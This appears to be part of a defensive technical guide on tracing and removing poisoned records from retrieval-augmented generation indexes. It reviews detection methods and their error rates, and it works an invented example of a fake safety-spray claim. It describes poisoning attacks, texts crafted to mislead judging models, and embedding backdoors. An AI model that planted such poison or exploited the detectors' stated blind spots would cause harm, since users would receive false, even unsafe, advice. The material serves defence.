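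Chen and colleagues used exact search, and they measured how often attacks succeeded but not how many correct answers each defence loses on clean data. Their results also depended on the embedding model. The search retrieved 42.6% of the poisoned passages with DPR, an older model, and 85.9% with Contriever. An operator should therefore treat filters as a way to reduce harm while someone finds and removes the poison.

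### Trace a reported answer

Tracing usually starts when a user reports a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a program that takes the question and the wrong answer and retrieves the top k texts. A language model judges whether each text encourages that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The program sets aside every text that does and searches again until it has k texts that don't.

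In tests with three attacks and three datasets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones. After removing the flagged texts, the operator asks the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the error probably comes from the language model itself.

RAGForensics works poorly when the poisoned texts contain instructions that mislead the model judging them. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the poisoned texts on two datasets. Across five datasets, the attacks still succeeded for 55% to 97% of questions after the detected texts were removed.

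Their replacement, RAGOrigin, ranks the collection by similarity to the question and divides it into blocks of k texts. The language model answers the question from one block at a time until half of the tested blocks don't produce the wrong answer. If k is 5 and the first 12 texts are poisoned, the first three blocks will probably produce the wrong answer and the next three won't, so the search for poison covers 30 texts.

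RAGOrigin then gives each text three scores: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a small language model predict the question, and how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer. It puts the scores on the same scale, averages them, and splits the texts into two groups. The group with the higher average is the suspected poison. In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean texts and missed fewer than 1% of poisoned ones. After removal, the attacks succeeded for at most 1% of questions. Tracing took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

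The split always produces two groups, even if no text is poisoned, so the operator needs other evidence that an attack caused the error. Tracing is also best done with exact search, because HNSW can miss a poisoned record.

### Trace before anyone complains

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) describes TRACE, which checks the retrieved passages for an answer that several of them promote. It does this before the language model replies, so it doesn't need a reported answer.

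For each passage, TRACE measures how strongly every token affects the model's probability of writing "Yes, the answer is:". A token's influence is the length of the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the token's vector. TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins adjacent tokens into phrases. If a phrase such as "Tim Cook" appears in at least four of five passages, TRACE repeats the measurement with that phrase as the text to predict. It raises an alarm if the same influential token then appears in at least three passages.

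With these settings, TRACE detected 88.1% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms for 13.2% of clean questions. With more sensitive settings, it detected over 90% of attacks for nearly every model tested. At those settings, it also identified part of the attacker's answer in about 90% of cases on two datasets and over 70% on HotpotQA. With Llama 3.1-8B, TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics.

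False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 questions retrieve poisoned passages, TRACE, with a detection rate of 88.1% and a false-alarm rate of 13.2%, would flag about 9 of them along with about 1,300 clean ones. False alarms are more common when clean passages agree with each other. The rate was 39.2% on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen before a more careful check.

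TRACE can't be expected to find a single poisoned text, such as CorruptRAG's. It might work against Divide and Doubt, whose passages all support the same answer in different words, but neither paper tests this.

An attacker may also change only one sentence in a genuine document. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) proposes tracing the attack to individual characters, because a short false phrase can go unnoticed in a score for the whole passage. An operator who locates the changed sentence can restore the earlier version instead of removing the whole document.

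### From one answer to 40 records

Tracing finds poison near one question. To find the rest, the operator searches the provenance records for other entries with the same source address, uploading account, signing key or import batch. If a vector doesn't match its text, the operator also checks other vectors from the same embedding service and model version. An attacker may have used several accounts, so the operator should also search for the false claim, using its exact words and questions on the same topic.

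In this invented example, an index holds 200,000 manuals, and a user reports that the assistant recommends a spray called SureStep instead of tying down a ladder. An exact search for the source of this advice finds four texts from two websites.

| Search | New records found | Poisoned | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the reported answer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Other records from the two websites | 29 | 25 | 4 |
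| The product's name and similar safety claims | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 6 |

The last search finds 11 poisoned records on three other websites, which a search by source would have missed. It also finds two genuine reviews that criticise the spray, and these should stay in the index. The four harmless pages from the first two websites should remain in quarantine, because whoever controls those sites could change them before the next import.

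All 40 vectors match their texts, so the attacker probably used the normal import route. Saved hash lists show that the first poisoned record arrived on 3 September. The last clean snapshot is from 2 September, and the operator has added 6,000 genuine records since then.

### Remove the records in order

The traceback experiments tested whether attacks still succeeded after removal, but not how deletion affects a search graph. The following order is based on how indexes store, copy and link their records.

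1. Save the live index files, provenance records, hash tree, search logs and reported answer in a separate place, then hash and sign the copy. Deletion changes neighbour lists, so nobody may be able to reconstruct the original graph later.
2. Hide all suspected records from results and block their sources and accounts, or the next import may add them again. If the software removes hidden records only after the search, raise efSearch as well. With efSearch at 40, the 40 hidden records could fill the whole list and leave no results.
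3. Delete the confirmed records from every replica, including their texts, full vectors and compressed vectors. Clear caches of search results and answers, which could otherwise repeat the false claim after the index is clean. Mark or replace old backups so that nobody restores the poison by mistake.
4. Repair or rebuild the graph on every machine that has its own.
5. Check the changes against the list of approved deletions, then sign the new root with a higher version number.
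6. Repeat the reported question in several wordings and rerun the tests on protected records, using both exact search and HNSW. Test each replica before it returns to service.

For the fourth step, the operator has several choices.

| Method | Advantage | Remaining risk | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as deleted | Takes effect quickly | The records stay in the files, and searches may still pass through them | Immediate quarantine |
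| Local repair | Changes only part of the graph | Some genuine records may become unreachable | A few deletions from a large index, followed by tests |
| Full rebuild | Replaces every link | It takes longer, and the new graph may miss different records | Many deletions, or links that an intruder may have edited |
| Restore a snapshot | Brings back a known set of records and links | It loses later additions and may contain poison that nobody has found | An intruder with broad write access and a reliable clean copy |

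In the ladder example, a full rebuild from the checked vectors is the best choice because an index of 200,000 records is fairly small, and restoring the snapshot would mean re-adding 6,000 genuine records. With a billion records, the operator would probably start with a local repair and rebuild only if the tests failed.

### When to embed everything again

If a false text has a correct vector, the operator can delete both without re-embedding the rest of the collection. If an intruder altered some vectors, the operator can use trusted hashes from before the attack to find which ones to replace. Without such hashes, the operator has to recompute every vector that the intruder could have changed, even if only to check it.

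The operator has to re-embed the whole collection if a single embedding model made all the vectors and has a backdoor with an unknown trigger, or if the operator must switch models, for example because the vendor has withdrawn the old one. The operator should build the new index separately, then switch the query model and the index together.

The operator should remove known false texts first, because a sound embedding model will place them near the same questions again.
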